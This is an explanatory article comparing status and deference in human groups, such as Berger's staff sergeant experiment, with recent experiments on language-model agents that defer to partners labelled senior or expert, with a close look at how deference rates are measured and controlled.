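# Status Hierarchies and Deference Among Interacting Language Models

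## What do status and deference mean, and how do they work in human groups?

A status hierarchy ranks the members of a group by status, which is the standing they have because of the respect and competence others attribute to them. The ranking is visible in who influences whom. Sociologists documented such hierarchies in juries, hospital wards and air crews in the 1950s. Researchers have recently begun to look for them among language models that work together, where one model may influence another because of a title or credential, regardless of the merit of what it writes.

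A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues the text it receives. An agent is a running copy of such a model that has its own instructions and conversation history and can exchange messages with other copies. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which come before everything else in the conversation. It often includes a persona, a description of who the model should be, such as a school principal or a junior developer. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share a task, such as one that drafts code and another that checks it.

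Two interacting agents may run on the same model. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis that adapts a classic human experiment to pairs of models, starts each copy without shared memory or prior context. Two copies of one model then differ only in the text they receive and in the randomness of the text they generate. A line in the system prompt can make one of them senior without changing the underlying model. Among people, rank and ability are much harder to separate, and a good deal of the sociology of status is an attempt to do so.

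### Status, power and other reasons to yield

*Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008), a review of research on rank in organisations, defines status as the extent to which others respect or admire a person or group. It defines power as asymmetric control over valued resources, which lets the powerful party grant or withhold something the other party wants. Status depends on other people's opinions, so an achievement that nobody notices doesn't change it. Each can lead to the other, since people give budgets to those they respect and may come to respect those who hold budgets, but a person can also have one without the other.

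Magee and Galinsky leave influence out of their definitions of status and power. They treat it as a possible effect of either, because a researcher who defines status as influence cannot study when status fails to produce influence. Under their definitions, one group member following another's advice does not by itself establish that the adviser has status.

People can gain rank through dominance, by using force or intimidation, or through prestige, when others freely look up to them for their skill or knowledge. *Power, status, and hierarchy* (van Kleef and Cheng, 2020) describes dominance and prestige as kinds of relationship or strategy through which people rise, whereas power and status are states a person is in. Usage of these terms varies widely between disciplines, and van Kleef and Cheng concede that the evidence for separate effects of power and status is mixed, partly because the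 same people tend to have both in ordinary life.

Deference here means moving one's judgement toward a partner's because of who the partner is. Conformity means moving it toward the judgement of others, usually a majority, regardless of their rank.

Suppose a hospital committee has to forecast how many patients a new clinic will see each day. A nurse writes down 40, then changes it to 60. If a senior consultant said 60 and she changed her figure because she thinks consultants are better judges, she deferred to his status. If she changed it because he decides on her promotion, she yielded to his power. He may have got his way by shouting down everyone who disagreed, which is dominance, or he may have influence because colleagues admire his record of good forecasts, which is prestige. If four other nurses all said 60 and she went along because of their number, she conformed. If she changed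 her figure because someone mentioned that the clinic across town was about to close, she responded to new information, which she could have done regardless of anyone's rank.

The minutes would show 40 and then 60 in every case. An experiment on status therefore has to keep the message and the number of people who support it constant, remove any power the partner has over the subject, and vary only who the partner is.

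### How equals become unequal

In the early 1950s, the social psychologist Robert Bales observed groups of strangers who began as equals and worked together to solve a problem. *Status Organizing Processes* (Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch, 1980), a review of the field, reports that these groups developed inequalities in who got the chance to speak, who spoke, whose contributions the others rated well and who influenced the decision. These four inequalities were closely correlated, and the order was quite stable once it had formed.

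Status hierarchies can form very quickly. Fisek and Ofshe (1970), in *The Process of status evolution*, studied 59 three-person discussion groups in which the experimenters had introduced no status differences. About half showed unequal participation from the first two minutes, and the rest became unequal after some interaction. Groups in such studies are "equal" only in the sense that nobody has assigned ranks, and those that were unequal from the start had probably picked up on some visible difference between their members.

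When members plainly differ from the start in age, sex, occupation or organisational rank, the group adopts the status order that already exists outside it. In E. Paul Torrance's 1954 study of bomber crews, for example, pilots had more influence on the crew's decisions than navigators, and navigators had more than gunners. This held even when the pilot was wrong, and even when the task was to make up a story about an ambiguous picture, which has little to do with flying.

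### Expectation states theory

Joseph Berger and his colleagues at Stanford developed expectation states theory to explain Bales's finding, then extended it to groups whose members differ from the outset. *Status characteristics and expectation states* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1965) gave the first version of that extension. It applies only to groups with a shared task, which excludes gatherings such as dinner parties. Members must also believe that some answers are better than others, want the better one, and consider it legitimate to take an answer from someone else.

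The process begins with a status characteristic, an attribute that raises or lowers expectations of competence. The characteristic has to become salient, the theory's term for members treating it as a usable cue. This happens when members differ on it or think it bears on the task. For example, two people working on a puzzle have more reason to attend to their academic positions if one is a professor and the other a student than if both are professors.

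Each member uses the cue to form performance expectations, which are beliefs about how good their own and their partner's future contributions will be. If there are several cues, people combine them. In the later form of the theory, they pool the cues that raise expectations, with each additional cue counting for less, and do the same with the cues that lower expectations. They then add the positive and negative results. A member's *expectation advantage* is their expectation for themselves minus their expectation for their partner.

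As a result, the member with the greater advantage gets more chances to speak, offers more suggestions, receives better evaluations for them and is less likely to give way in a disagreement. Berger's group called the ranking on these four behaviours the "observable power and prestige order". The name is unfortunate because the ranking describes conduct in the discussion and requires neither control over resources nor prestige in the sense given above.

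The order lasts because the behaviour appears to confirm the expectations behind it. The student keeps asking the professor for ideas, so the professor offers more of them, has more of them accepted, and by the end seems to be the better puzzler. Ridgeway (2014), in *Why Status Matters for Inequality*, writes that people with a status advantage speak up eagerly while others hesitate, and that the same idea "sounds better" when it comes from someone with that advantage. The 1980 review by Berger and colleagues describes a study by Philip Goldberg that demonstrated this last point directly. Female college students judged an article that carried either a man's or a woman's name, and they rated it significantly higher under the man's name. This loop can occur even if the first expectation was wrong, so a hierarchy's stability is not evidence that it ranks people by ability.

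Members do not have to believe in the ranking themselves. Ridgeway stresses that they only need to think most people do, because they then expect others to judge them by it and adjust their behavior.

In *Is Deference the Price of Being Seen as Reasonable?*, Ridgeway and Nakagawa (2017) ask what low-ranked members gain by deferring. They define low-status deference as accepting the judgements of higher-status members on group decisions even when one's own judgement differs. They argue that members who yield earn modest respect because the group sees them as reasonable, able at least to recognise the better answer. In one of their experiments, 188 American adults were told that they had scored 3 out of 10 on an ability test while two (fictitious) teammates had scored 6 and 7. The participants then rated how a teammate would view them if they gave way in a disagreement and if they did not,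 and they expected more respect for giving way. Two further experiments indicated that higher-status members do grant this respect and that receiving it ties low-status members more closely to the group.

People have at least two motives for yielding to a superior. They may think the superior is probably right, or they may yield because resistance would look unreasonable. Expectation states theory is mainly about the first motive, and Ridgeway and Nakagawa's account adds the second. It is often impossible to tell from a transcript of the discussion which motive was present.

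### Characteristics that count without being relevant

Status characteristics are either specific or diffuse. A specific characteristic concerns one skill, such as reading or mathematics, and carries expectations about clearly defined tasks. A diffuse characteristic, such as sex, education or military rank, carries expectations about a wider range of tasks. For an attribute to be diffuse, people must value one state of it above another, associate each state with particular abilities or traits, and also associate each state with a general quality, such as intelligence, that isn't tied to specific tasks. People may rank a group lower overall and still rate its members higher on some traits, such as kindness.

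The theory's boldest assumption is that people use a status characteristic even when it has no known bearing on the task, unless they already believe it to be irrelevant. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1971) make this assumption in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1972. They use basketball to illustrate the exception. People who know that one player is a professor and the other a student don't infer who shoots better, because they take academic standing and athletic ability to be independent. On an unfamiliar task they have no such belief, so the theory predicts that they will expect the professor to do better. Berger and his colleagues call this the burden of proof process, because the burden is on showing that status does not matter.

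The assumption explains Torrance's pilots. But real crews have a history together, and a gunner might have had other reasons to stay on good terms with his pilot.

### The experiment with the staff sergeants

To avoid these complications, Berger and colleagues studied 180 US Air Force staff sergeants in pairs whose members never saw each other. The experimenters told both members of a pair that one of them was a staff sergeant and the other was either a captain or an airman third class. Each man knew his own rank, so he concluded that his partner held the other one. In fact both were staff sergeants. The partner supposedly came from a distant unit, so there was no line of command between them. This largely removed power, in the sense of control over rewards and punishments, from the situation.

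The sergeants looked at a large rectangle made up of small black and white ones and decided whether it contained more black or more white. The experimenters had picked patterns for which people chose white about half the time, so the sergeants had very little basis for a judgment. But the experimenters told them that every item had a correct answer, that the skill was "contrast sensitivity", and that it was unrelated to artistic or mathematical ability.

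In each trial, the sergeant pressed a button to make an initial choice, saw a light that supposedly showed his partner's initial choice, and then made a final choice. The light conveyed only a choice of black or white, without any argument or tone of voice. The lights ran through a control unit, so the experimenters decided when the two men would seem to disagree. They also told the men repeatedly that using the other's advice was legitimate and necessary and that only a correct final choice mattered, so that nobody would stick to an initial answer just to be consistent.

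The measure was the probability of an S-response (S for "stay"), in which the subject kept his initial choice after a disagreement. A lower probability meant that he yielded more often and that his partner had more influence over him. Comparing men who held different beliefs about their partner's rank provided evidence about how status affected this influence.

Sixty-five of the sergeants knew only their partner's supposed rank. Another 58 also learned whether the partner's score on the Army's general classification test was above or below their own, with the higher score always going to the higher rank. The remaining 57 learned all of this and were also told that people with higher scores on that test did better at contrast sensitivity.

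| What the sergeant knew about his partner | Stayed with own choice, partner an "airman" | Stayed with own choice, partner a "captain" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank only | 81% (31 men) | 75% (34 men) | 6 points |
| Rank and relative test score | 82% (28 men) | 74% (30 men) | 8 points |
| Rank, score, and a stated link between score and task | 88% (28 men) | 74% (29 men) | 14 points |

All three rows show the predicted direction, but status only influenced these judgements and did not determine them. The averages imply about 38 disagreements per man, so a sergeant who knew only the other man's rank gave way roughly nine times to a captain and seven times to an airman. Even against the captain, he kept his own answer three times out of four, though the task gave him almost nothing to base it on.

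Berger's group matched each row to one assumption of the theory. The rank-only row tests whether a difference in rank becomes salient without further help. The middle row tests the burden of proof assumption. The comparison of scores was meant to make the status difference salient, so a missing gap would suggest that people had failed to carry that difference over to the new task. The bottom row also supplies the link between status and the new task, and tests whether people then form expectations that match the ranks. The gap is smallest in the rank-only row, where the means and standard deviations put it at about 1.5 standard errors, short of the 2 or so that researchers usually want before they rule out chance. The gaps in the middle and bottom rows are 2.7 and 4.1 standard errors, but in those rows the partner's test score also gives the sergeant some reason to think him more or less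 able, so rank is not the only thing that varies. Berger and colleagues regard the results as confirming each of their assumptions. Taken by itself, the experiment supports the effect of rank combined with a hint about ability more firmly than the effect of rank alone.

The table shows that extra information made the sergeants more resistant to a partner they believed was an airman, but barely changed their response to one they believed was a captain. In interviews afterwards, some men doubted that sergeants differed much in ability from younger enlisted men. The authors suggest this doubt as an explanation, since the test scores presumably removed it. The table doesn't include sergeants who believed their partner was also a sergeant, so it is impossible to tell how much of each gap comes from yielding more to captains and how much from yielding less to airmen.

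Other experiments besides the one with the sergeants support the claim about irrelevant status. James Moore had run the same kind of task in 1968 with 85 junior college students, who believed that their partner came either from a nearby high school or from Stanford. About half of them also heard that students from the higher-ranking school did better at such tasks. Students who thought their partner was from Stanford yielded more, and hearing about the link with the task made no significant difference. Lee Freese later showed that a belief can block this effect. He gave his subjects a score on one invented ability and told them either that it went together with a second ability or that people high in one were low in the other. On the contrast task, the score affected how often subjects stayed with their own choice only if they believed that the two abilities went together.

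Attributes that people share may weaken the effect of those on which they differ, but the evidence is mixed. Marjorie Seashore paired white women at a junior college with a partner whose form identified her as a Black Stanford student, and varied race and school in her control groups. She found no differences between the conditions. Cohen, Kiker and Kruse suspected that the form had weakened the effect of the women's differences by also showing that the partner was the same age and sex, which made the two seem alike. When they repeated the experiment with and without the information about age, shared age did reduce the effect of the difference. In Murray Webster's experiments, however, partners differed in the task ability itself, and telling them that they were alike in some unconnected respect changed nothing. Berger and colleagues' 1980 review accordingly assumed that a shared attribute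 has an effect only if group members see a connection between it and the task, whereas an attribute on which they differ can have an effect without one.

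## How is deference between language models measured?

In most experiments on language models, as in the one with the sergeants, an agent answers alone, sees a partner's answer and then answers again. The experiments differ in what they count as deference and which trials they include in the total, and these choices can create a gap in measured deference that has nothing to do with status.

### Deference rate and deference asymmetry

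In Barkett's experiment, two agents each rate how positive a film review is on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then learns about its partner, sees both ratings and may revise its own. An agent defers if it changes its rating by more than 0.01 in the direction of its partner's first rating. This gives two measures:

deference rate = trials in which the agent moves toward its partner's initial answer ÷ all trials

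deference asymmetry = lower-status agent's deference rate − higher-status agent's deference rate

If the junior agent yields in 50 of 100 trials and the senior agent in 30, the asymmetry is 20 percentage points. An asymmetry of zero means that both yield equally often, whether that is always, never or somewhere in between.

The deference rate ignores how far a model moves. If the partner's rating is 0.90, a move from 0.60 to 0.62 counts as much as a move from 0.60 to 0.90. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compares the shift in a model's confidence after advice with the shift that Bayes' rule would prescribe. Opposing advice moved confidence 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribed, and supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. This comparison can distinguish excessive yielding from sensible yielding, which a count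 of moves cannot.

The denominator causes a more serious problem. An agent can't move toward a partner that has already given the same answer, so trials without an initial disagreement never count as deference, but they remain in the total. If there are *N* trials, *K* disagreements and *M* moves toward the partner, then *M*/*N* = (*K*/*N*) × (*M*/*K*). In words:

deference rate = rate of initial disagreement × rate of moving when there is a disagreement

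Suppose an agent moves toward its partner in 80% of disagreements, whoever the partner is. If two copies of one model disagree on 50 of 100 items, an agent moves on 40, so its deference rate across all items is 40%. If two different models disagree on 95 of the 100 items, an agent moves on 76, so its rate is 76%. The second rate is nearly twice the first, even though agents in both pairs are equally likely to move when they disagree.

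Asymmetry has the same weakness. Both members of a pair face the same disagreements, so asymmetry equals the disagreement rate times the difference between their rates of moving. Suppose a junior agent moves in 90% of disagreements and a senior one in 50%, a difference of 40 points. The asymmetry is then 20 points for the identical copies, which disagree 50% of the time, and 38 points for the different models, which disagree 95% of the time.

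Disagreement rates vary widely between models. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave the same 4,900 exam questions to groups of five copies of a model. Copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048 questions, copies of Qwen3-Plus on 337, copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 141 and copies of Llama-3-8B on 67. Barkett tested pairs of identical models and pairs of different models, so comparing the two kinds of pair also requires their disagreement rates.

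One remedy is to measure deference as a share of disagreements only, as Berger's team did. Another is to script the partner so that it always disagrees, as the control unit did through the sergeants' lights. Even with the first remedy, different kinds of pairs may disagree on different kinds of questions. Copies of one model tend to disagree when the model is unsure, while two different models may also disagree when each is confident. It is therefore safest to compare two status labels within the same kind of pair.

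### Conformity and Obstinacy

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, use measures that already leave out cases of agreement. They study multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. For an agent with one partner, they define:

Conformity = P(new answer = partner's previous answer | the two previous answers differed)

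Obstinacy = P(new answer = own previous answer | the two previous answers differed)

Conformity and Obstinacy need not add up to 1, because an agent can switch to a third answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a Conformity of 0.386 and an Obstinacy of 0.217, so it gave a third answer in about 40% of disagreements.

Conformity can exceed Obstinacy for a reason unrelated to the partner's identity: the agent may have thought the partner's answer more likely from the start. Choi, Zhu and Li separate the two influences with a simple model of belief. The agent attaches a weight to every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After a round of debate, it adds *w*(self) to the weight of its own previous answer and *w*(peer) to the weight of its partner's. The difference between the measures is then:

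Conformity − Obstinacy = [(weight of partner's answer − weight of own answer) + (*w*(peer) − *w*(self))] ÷ total weight after the update

The first bracket is the belief difference and the second is the identity bias. For example, suppose an agent has weights of 5 on answer A, 3 on B and 2 on C. It answers A and its partner answers B. If *w*(self) is 1 and *w*(peer) is 4, the weights become 6, 7 and 2, out of a total of 15. Conformity is 7/15 and Obstinacy is 6/15. The difference of 1/15 is the sum of a belief difference of −2/15, which is negative because the agent initially favoured its own answer, and an identity bias of +3/15.

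The Identity Bias Coefficient estimates a real model's identity bias by comparing results with and without the labels that tell an agent which answer is its own and which is its peer's. It equals Conformity minus Obstinacy with the labels, minus the same difference without them. For Qwen2.5-32B on medical exam questions, this was 0.608 − 0.024 = 0.584. The calculation assumes that removing the labels equalises the two added weights without changing their sum.

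"Identity" here means only self or peer, and neither agent has a rank, so the coefficient measures how much an agent prefers its partner's answer to its own. To measure deference to status, a researcher would compare Conformity toward the same partner when it is labelled senior and when it is labelled junior.

### Measuring influence in longer conversations

An agent may change its view several times in a conversation, so researchers need a fixed point of comparison. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss over 12 turns which of two texts was better. One was called "General Public" and the other had a title such as Judge or Expert. The researchers compared the General Public agent's verdicts at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12 with the titled agent's verdict at turn 2, and treated a rise in agreement after turn 1 as authority bias.

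They report agreement as a percentage and as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two agents each prefer the first text 80% of the time, they will agree in 68% of cases by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree in 84% of cases, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

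A rise in agreement is weak evidence of authority without a comparison group, as the researchers' second experiment shows. They took conversations between two General Public agents and changed only the second agent's label. Among GPT-4o agents judging 80 pairs of texts, agreement rose from 73 pairs to 79 by turn 4 when neither agent had a title, and from 43 to 50 when the second was a Judge. These rises are almost equal, but disagreements fell by a much larger proportion with the untitled partner, from 7 to 1, than with the Judge, from 37 to 30. Ties may explain part of this difference, because GPT-4o often scored the two texts equally in its titled roles and the other agent tended not to follow a tie. The researchers conclude that titled agents hold their positions while the General Public agent is flexible.

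Other studies leave the verdict to a judge model, which reads the conversation and decides whether one agent persuaded the other. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave agents personas such as principal and teacher and used GPT-5 as the judge. Their measure is:

persuasion success = conversations marked "persuaded" ÷ all conversations

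The status effect is the success rate when the higher-status agent persuades, minus the rate when the lower-status agent does. Three human annotators agreed with the judge in 83% of cases, with a kappa of 0.64. This agreement is reasonable for this kind of judgement, but the status effects are only 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points.

Random errors by the judge would make such effects look smaller. If the judge is wrong 17% of the time whether or not persuasion took place, a true gap of 6 points would be measured as about 4. Errors that depend on status are more worrying, because the measured bias could then come from the judge. For example, a judge model that favours principals might mistake a teacher's politeness for agreement. Removing titles from the transcripts before the judge reads them would guard against this.

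### Controls for status

To attribute a move to status, an experiment needs comparisons that rule out other causes.

The simplest control is a pair of agents with equal status. Barkett gives both agents the same moderate status in one condition, so any asymmetry must come from something else, such as the wording of the two prompts. Comparing unequal pairs with this one also shows whether a status difference makes the junior agent yield more or the senior agent yield less, which the experiment with the sergeants could not show.

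A second control keeps the message the same and changes only the label. An agent with a senior persona may write longer or more confident arguments, which could persuade a partner regardless of the title. The relabelled conversations in *Belief in Authority* remove this difference in the arguments.

#### A second answer with no partner

Agents also change their answers when nobody disagrees with them. Hao and colleagues measured how often this happens, using the questions on which their five GPT-4o agents had disagreed. Without the eight that lacked later records, there were 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent–question pairs. Each agent reconsidered the same first answer in three separate conditions: without seeing its peers' responses, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

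Agents changed 36.98% of their answers when they had no information about their peers. They changed 46.85% when they saw their peers' answers and 50.56% when they also saw the reasoning. Researchers who tested only the second condition might have attributed the whole 46.85% to conformity.

Hao and colleagues count a change as "strict conformity" only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing its peers' answers without their reasoning. This happened in 960 (29.30%) of the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer alone. In another 487 cases, the agent also kept its answer after seeing its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading their reasoning. Of the 960 strict conformity changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

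Subtracting the rate at which a model changes its answers without peers from the rate with peers is a less reliable correction. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07% of its answers when it reconsidered alone but 47.83% after seeing its peers' answers, so subtraction would give it a negative rate of conformity. The rate also depends on how the request is worded. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

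The strict measure can err in two ways because it relies on a single attempt without peers. An agent that changes its answer at random may keep it on that attempt, then switch to a peer's answer on the attempt with peers, which would look like conformity. The measure also excludes every agent that changed its answer when alone, so it may miss some that their peers would have swayed. Repeating the attempt without peers would show how large these errors are.

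Random wavering is an even greater problem with ratings such as Barkett's. If an agent ignores its partner, an identical copy, and rates the review afresh, its first rating, its partner's rating and its second rating are three independent draws from the same distribution. The agent then appears to defer whenever its first rating is the lowest or highest of the three, which happens two times in three if there are no ties. Real agents can see their first rating and are probably steadier. The asymmetry cancels out false deference only if both agents waver equally, and a prompt that describes an agent as a junior trainee might make it less steady even when alone. Researchers should therefore run the control without a partner once with each status label.

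#### The same answer with no speaker

An agent might also respond to an answer in its prompt regardless of who gave it. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this on six small open-weight models and seven sets of questions. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, received a block of text and answered again. In the main conditions, the block contained six lines, each asserting the wrong option that the model had initially rated most likely, and only the supposed source of the lines varied. They measured the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned.

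| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer | 19.7% |
| An option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer, from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer, from named peers in a conversational style | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

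Most of the effect remained without a speaker. The expert panel raised the rate 12.9 points above the rate without a speaker, with increases in all six models. When the researchers hid the answer options in a test on two of the models, the rate without a speaker was 75.4% and the panel added only 2.1 points.

Hu and Qu recommend that studies report how often a model changes its answer after a plain request to answer again, after a statement with no speaker, and after a statement with a labelled source, along with the difference between the last two rates. They also recommend that studies varying the number of speakers compare several speakers with one repeated statement. In their test of two models, the models abandoned 91.6% of correct answers after a single unattributed statement and 51.3% after a statement from one named speaker.

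The bare statement may still have an implied speaker. These models are trained to respond to a user, and may treat an unattributed line in the prompt as the user's own claim. This could explain why attributing the answer to "Person 1" made it less persuasive. Hu and Qu argue that there is no hidden speaker, since the bare statement was already about as persuasive as one attributed to an expert, but the same result would be expected if the model took the statement to come from the user. They use "speaker-free" only to mean that the prompt names no source.

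The right baseline also depends on the question. Comparing the expert panel with the bare statement shows how much of a change depends on having a speaker, a difference of 12.9 points. Comparing the panel with ordinary people who give the same answer shows what status adds, a difference of 22 points. Even the larger difference reflects more than rank, since the panel came with an introductory sentence as well as a title, and Hu and Qu found that this framing produced most of the effect.

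#### What the agent says and what it can see

All these measures depend on stated answers, which may vary with the audience. In four of the six models tested in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), conformity tended to rise when votes were public. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the models' internal activity instead. They asked questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, and had scripted peers insist on a wrong answer such as Rome. In three of four models, the internal activity of agents that gave in still represented the original country (here, Spain). A changed answer therefore does not show that the model has lost the reasoning behind its first answer.

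Ni and Zou also found that deference can depend heavily on whether the prompt shows a model its own earlier answer. Faced with three peers, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see that answer and on 89% when the answer was replaced with the words "(answer submitted)". Deference rates are therefore hard to compare between experiments that show agents their first answers and experiments that hide them.

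## Does telling identical models that one is senior make the other defer?

In a January 2026 thesis, Barkett paired two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and used prompts to label one a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". The junior moved toward the senior's rating in 59.2% of trials, while the senior moved toward the junior's in 24.1%. When both copies had the same moderate status, the rates were 42.5% and 44.1%. The labels clearly had an effect, but much of it, and possibly all, came from the senior keeping its own rating, so it is less certain that the labels made the junior more willing to yield.

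### How each trial worked

Barkett sampled 500 film reviews at random from a public collection. Each trial used one review and two new agents, whose system prompts described their status from the start. The trial then had four phases:

1. Each agent read the review and rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive).
2. Each agent read about its partner's education, experience, achievements, institution and expertise, and learned that the partner would see its own background too.
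3. Each agent saw both ratings.
4. Each agent kept or revised its rating.

The prompt for the last phase closely follows what Berger's team told the staff sergeants about taking advice, and adds that many raters find their partner's judgement helpful. It therefore gave agents of every rank some encouragement to change their answers. The agents also had to reply with only a number, so they could not reason in writing first.

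In two of the six conditions, both agents ran on GPT-4.1-nano. In the other four, the second agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model that Barkett treats as less capable. The methods chapter lists 50 trials per condition, but the results cover 497 to 499, and the confidence intervals are consistent with the larger figure.

| Second agent's model | Status labels | First agent (GPT-4.1-nano) deferred | Second agent deferred | Second minus first, in points (95% interval) |
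|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 (30.9 to 39.4) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Both moderate | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.0) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 (36.1 to 44.7) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 (−4.6 to −1.6) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Both moderate | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 (0.8 to 3.8) |
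| GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 (−2.0 to 1.2) |

The last column is the second agent's deference rate minus the first's. In the fourth row, the second agent is the senior one, so the negative figure means the junior deferred slightly more often. The deference asymmetry in that row (lower-status rate minus higher-status rate) is +3.0 points.

Between identical models, the senior label lowered an agent's deference rate by about 18 points and the junior label raised it by about 15, compared with an equal-status condition that the experiment with the sergeants lacked. In the mixed pairs, only GPT-4.1-nano responded much to its label, deferring 75.7% of the time with moderate status and 37.1% as the senior. GPT-3.5-turbo stayed between 74% and 78% regardless of its label. Barkett concludes that status makes the higher-ranked agent resist influence but does not directly make the lower-ranked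 agent yield. The 15-point rise for the junior copy of GPT-4.1-nano seems at first to contradict this.

### How often the first ratings differed

What these rates mean depends on how often the first ratings differed. Barkett does not report this, but it can be estimated from the confidence intervals.

For the identical pair with equal labels, the interval around the agents' 1.6-point difference extends only about 1.3 points either way. It would extend about 6 points if their moves had been unrelated. The narrower interval implies that in almost every trial, either both agents moved or neither did. Its width implies that exactly one agent moved in about 11 of the 497 trials.

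The simplest explanation is that the ratings differed in about 44% of trials and that both agents moved nearly every time they differed. The same calculation for all six conditions gives these estimates:

| Second agent's model | Status labels | Trials in which at least one agent moved | Of those, first agent moved | Of those, second agent moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | First senior, second junior | 59% | 40% | nearly 100% |
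| GPT-4.1-nano | Both moderate | 44% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 78% | 48% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77% | nearly 100% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Both moderate | 78% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 77% | 98% | 98% |

These figures are inferences from the published intervals. They give only a minimum for the disagreement rate, because in some trials the ratings may have differed and neither agent changed its rating.

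In the mixed pairs, at least one agent changed its rating in 77% or 78% of trials under every set of labels, as expected if the two models rate about that share of the reviews differently. In the identical pairs, the share rose from 44% with equal labels to 59% with unequal ones. The status descriptions may have caused this rise by affecting the agents' first ratings, since they were already in the system prompt at that point. An agent described as a senior expert may rate a review a little differently from one described as a trainee. If so, the unequal labels created more disagreements, and the junior's deference rate rose because it had more occasions to defer. With equal labels, the same agent already changed its rating on nearly every such occasion.

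Alternatively, the identical copies may have differed just as often under equal labels but ignored the smallest gaps between their ratings, and the junior label may have made an agent respond to those gaps. Barkett's logs of every rating could show which explanation is right. A new experiment could avoid this ambiguity by assigning the labels after the first rating.

Whichever explanation is right, the senior moved less often even though it had at least as many chances to move. In trials where at least one agent moved, GPT-4.1-nano in the identical pairs moved 96% of the time with moderate status and about 40% of the time as the senior. In the mixed pairs, its share fell from 97% to 48%. The raw asymmetry was larger in the mixed pair than in the identical one, at 40.5 points against 35.1. After dividing each by the share of trials with any movement, the mixed pair has the smaller asymmetry,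 at about 52 points against 59.

If agents with equal labels really did move in almost every disagreement, the rate had little room to rise, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of the junior label. The encouraging final prompt may have caused the high rate. A prompt that only asked for a final rating would probably lower the rate and make any effect of the junior label easier to detect.

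Random wavering is also an unlikely explanation for the high rates under equal labels, because two agents that ignored each other would not move their estimates toward each other in nearly every disagreement. However, Barkett has no control without a partner, and the agents may have been responding to a second number in the prompt, regardless of who supplied it.

The relabelled conversations that Choi and colleagues studied partly parallel the senior's resistance. With DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that seldom scored two texts equally, giving the second speaker a title made it agree less often with the first speaker on one set of texts but had no consistent effect on another. On the first set, of 80 pairs of texts, the two speakers' first verdicts matched for 93.8% of pairs when neither had a title and for 80.0% to 87.5% when the second speaker had one of nine titles. On the other set, of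 60 pairs, they matched for 86.7% without a title and for 85.0% to 91.7% with one.

### Does the more capable model dominate?

Barkett also concludes that differences in capability outweigh differences in status, based on trials in which both agents had equal labels. As the second agent, GPT-3.5-turbo moved toward GPT-4.1-nano in 77.9% of trials, whereas GPT-4.1-nano moved toward its own copy in 44.1%. This 33.8-point gap is more than twice the 15.2 points that Barkett attributes to the junior label.

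The comparison changes both the partner and the model under study, so the gap could simply mean that GPT-3.5-turbo is generally readier to revise its answers. GPT-4.1-nano's behaviour is a bigger problem. If agents deferred to capability, this stronger model should have yielded less to a weaker partner than to an equal one, but its rate of yielding rose from 42.5% to 75.7%. That rise is almost as large as the gap that is supposed to show the weaker model deferring. With equal labels, the mixed pair had an asymmetry of only 2.2 points. Barkett set 10 points as the minimum for a meaningful asymmetry, so by that standard the difference in capability produced no hierarchy.

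More frequent disagreement would explain why both rates were high. The estimates above suggest that the first ratings differed in at least 78% of trials in the mixed pair and 44% in the identical one, and that agents in both kinds of pair then changed their ratings almost every time. If so, the supposed effect of capability is an effect of how often the models disagreed. This is an inference until someone checks the logged ratings.

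It is also unclear how the agents could have known which of them was more capable. The printed prompts do not name the partner's model. An agent saw the partner's assigned background and its rating of a film review, and a single rating reveals very little about the model that produced it. Barkett suggests that the models implicitly represent their relative capabilities, but does not identify what information they could use to do so.

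The thesis also does not establish that GPT-4.1-nano was better at this task. Barkett ranks the models by their technical specifications, such as how much text they can take in at once, and by the general improvement between generations. The reviews are labeled positive or negative, so Barkett could have compared the models' accuracy, but the results do not include that comparison.

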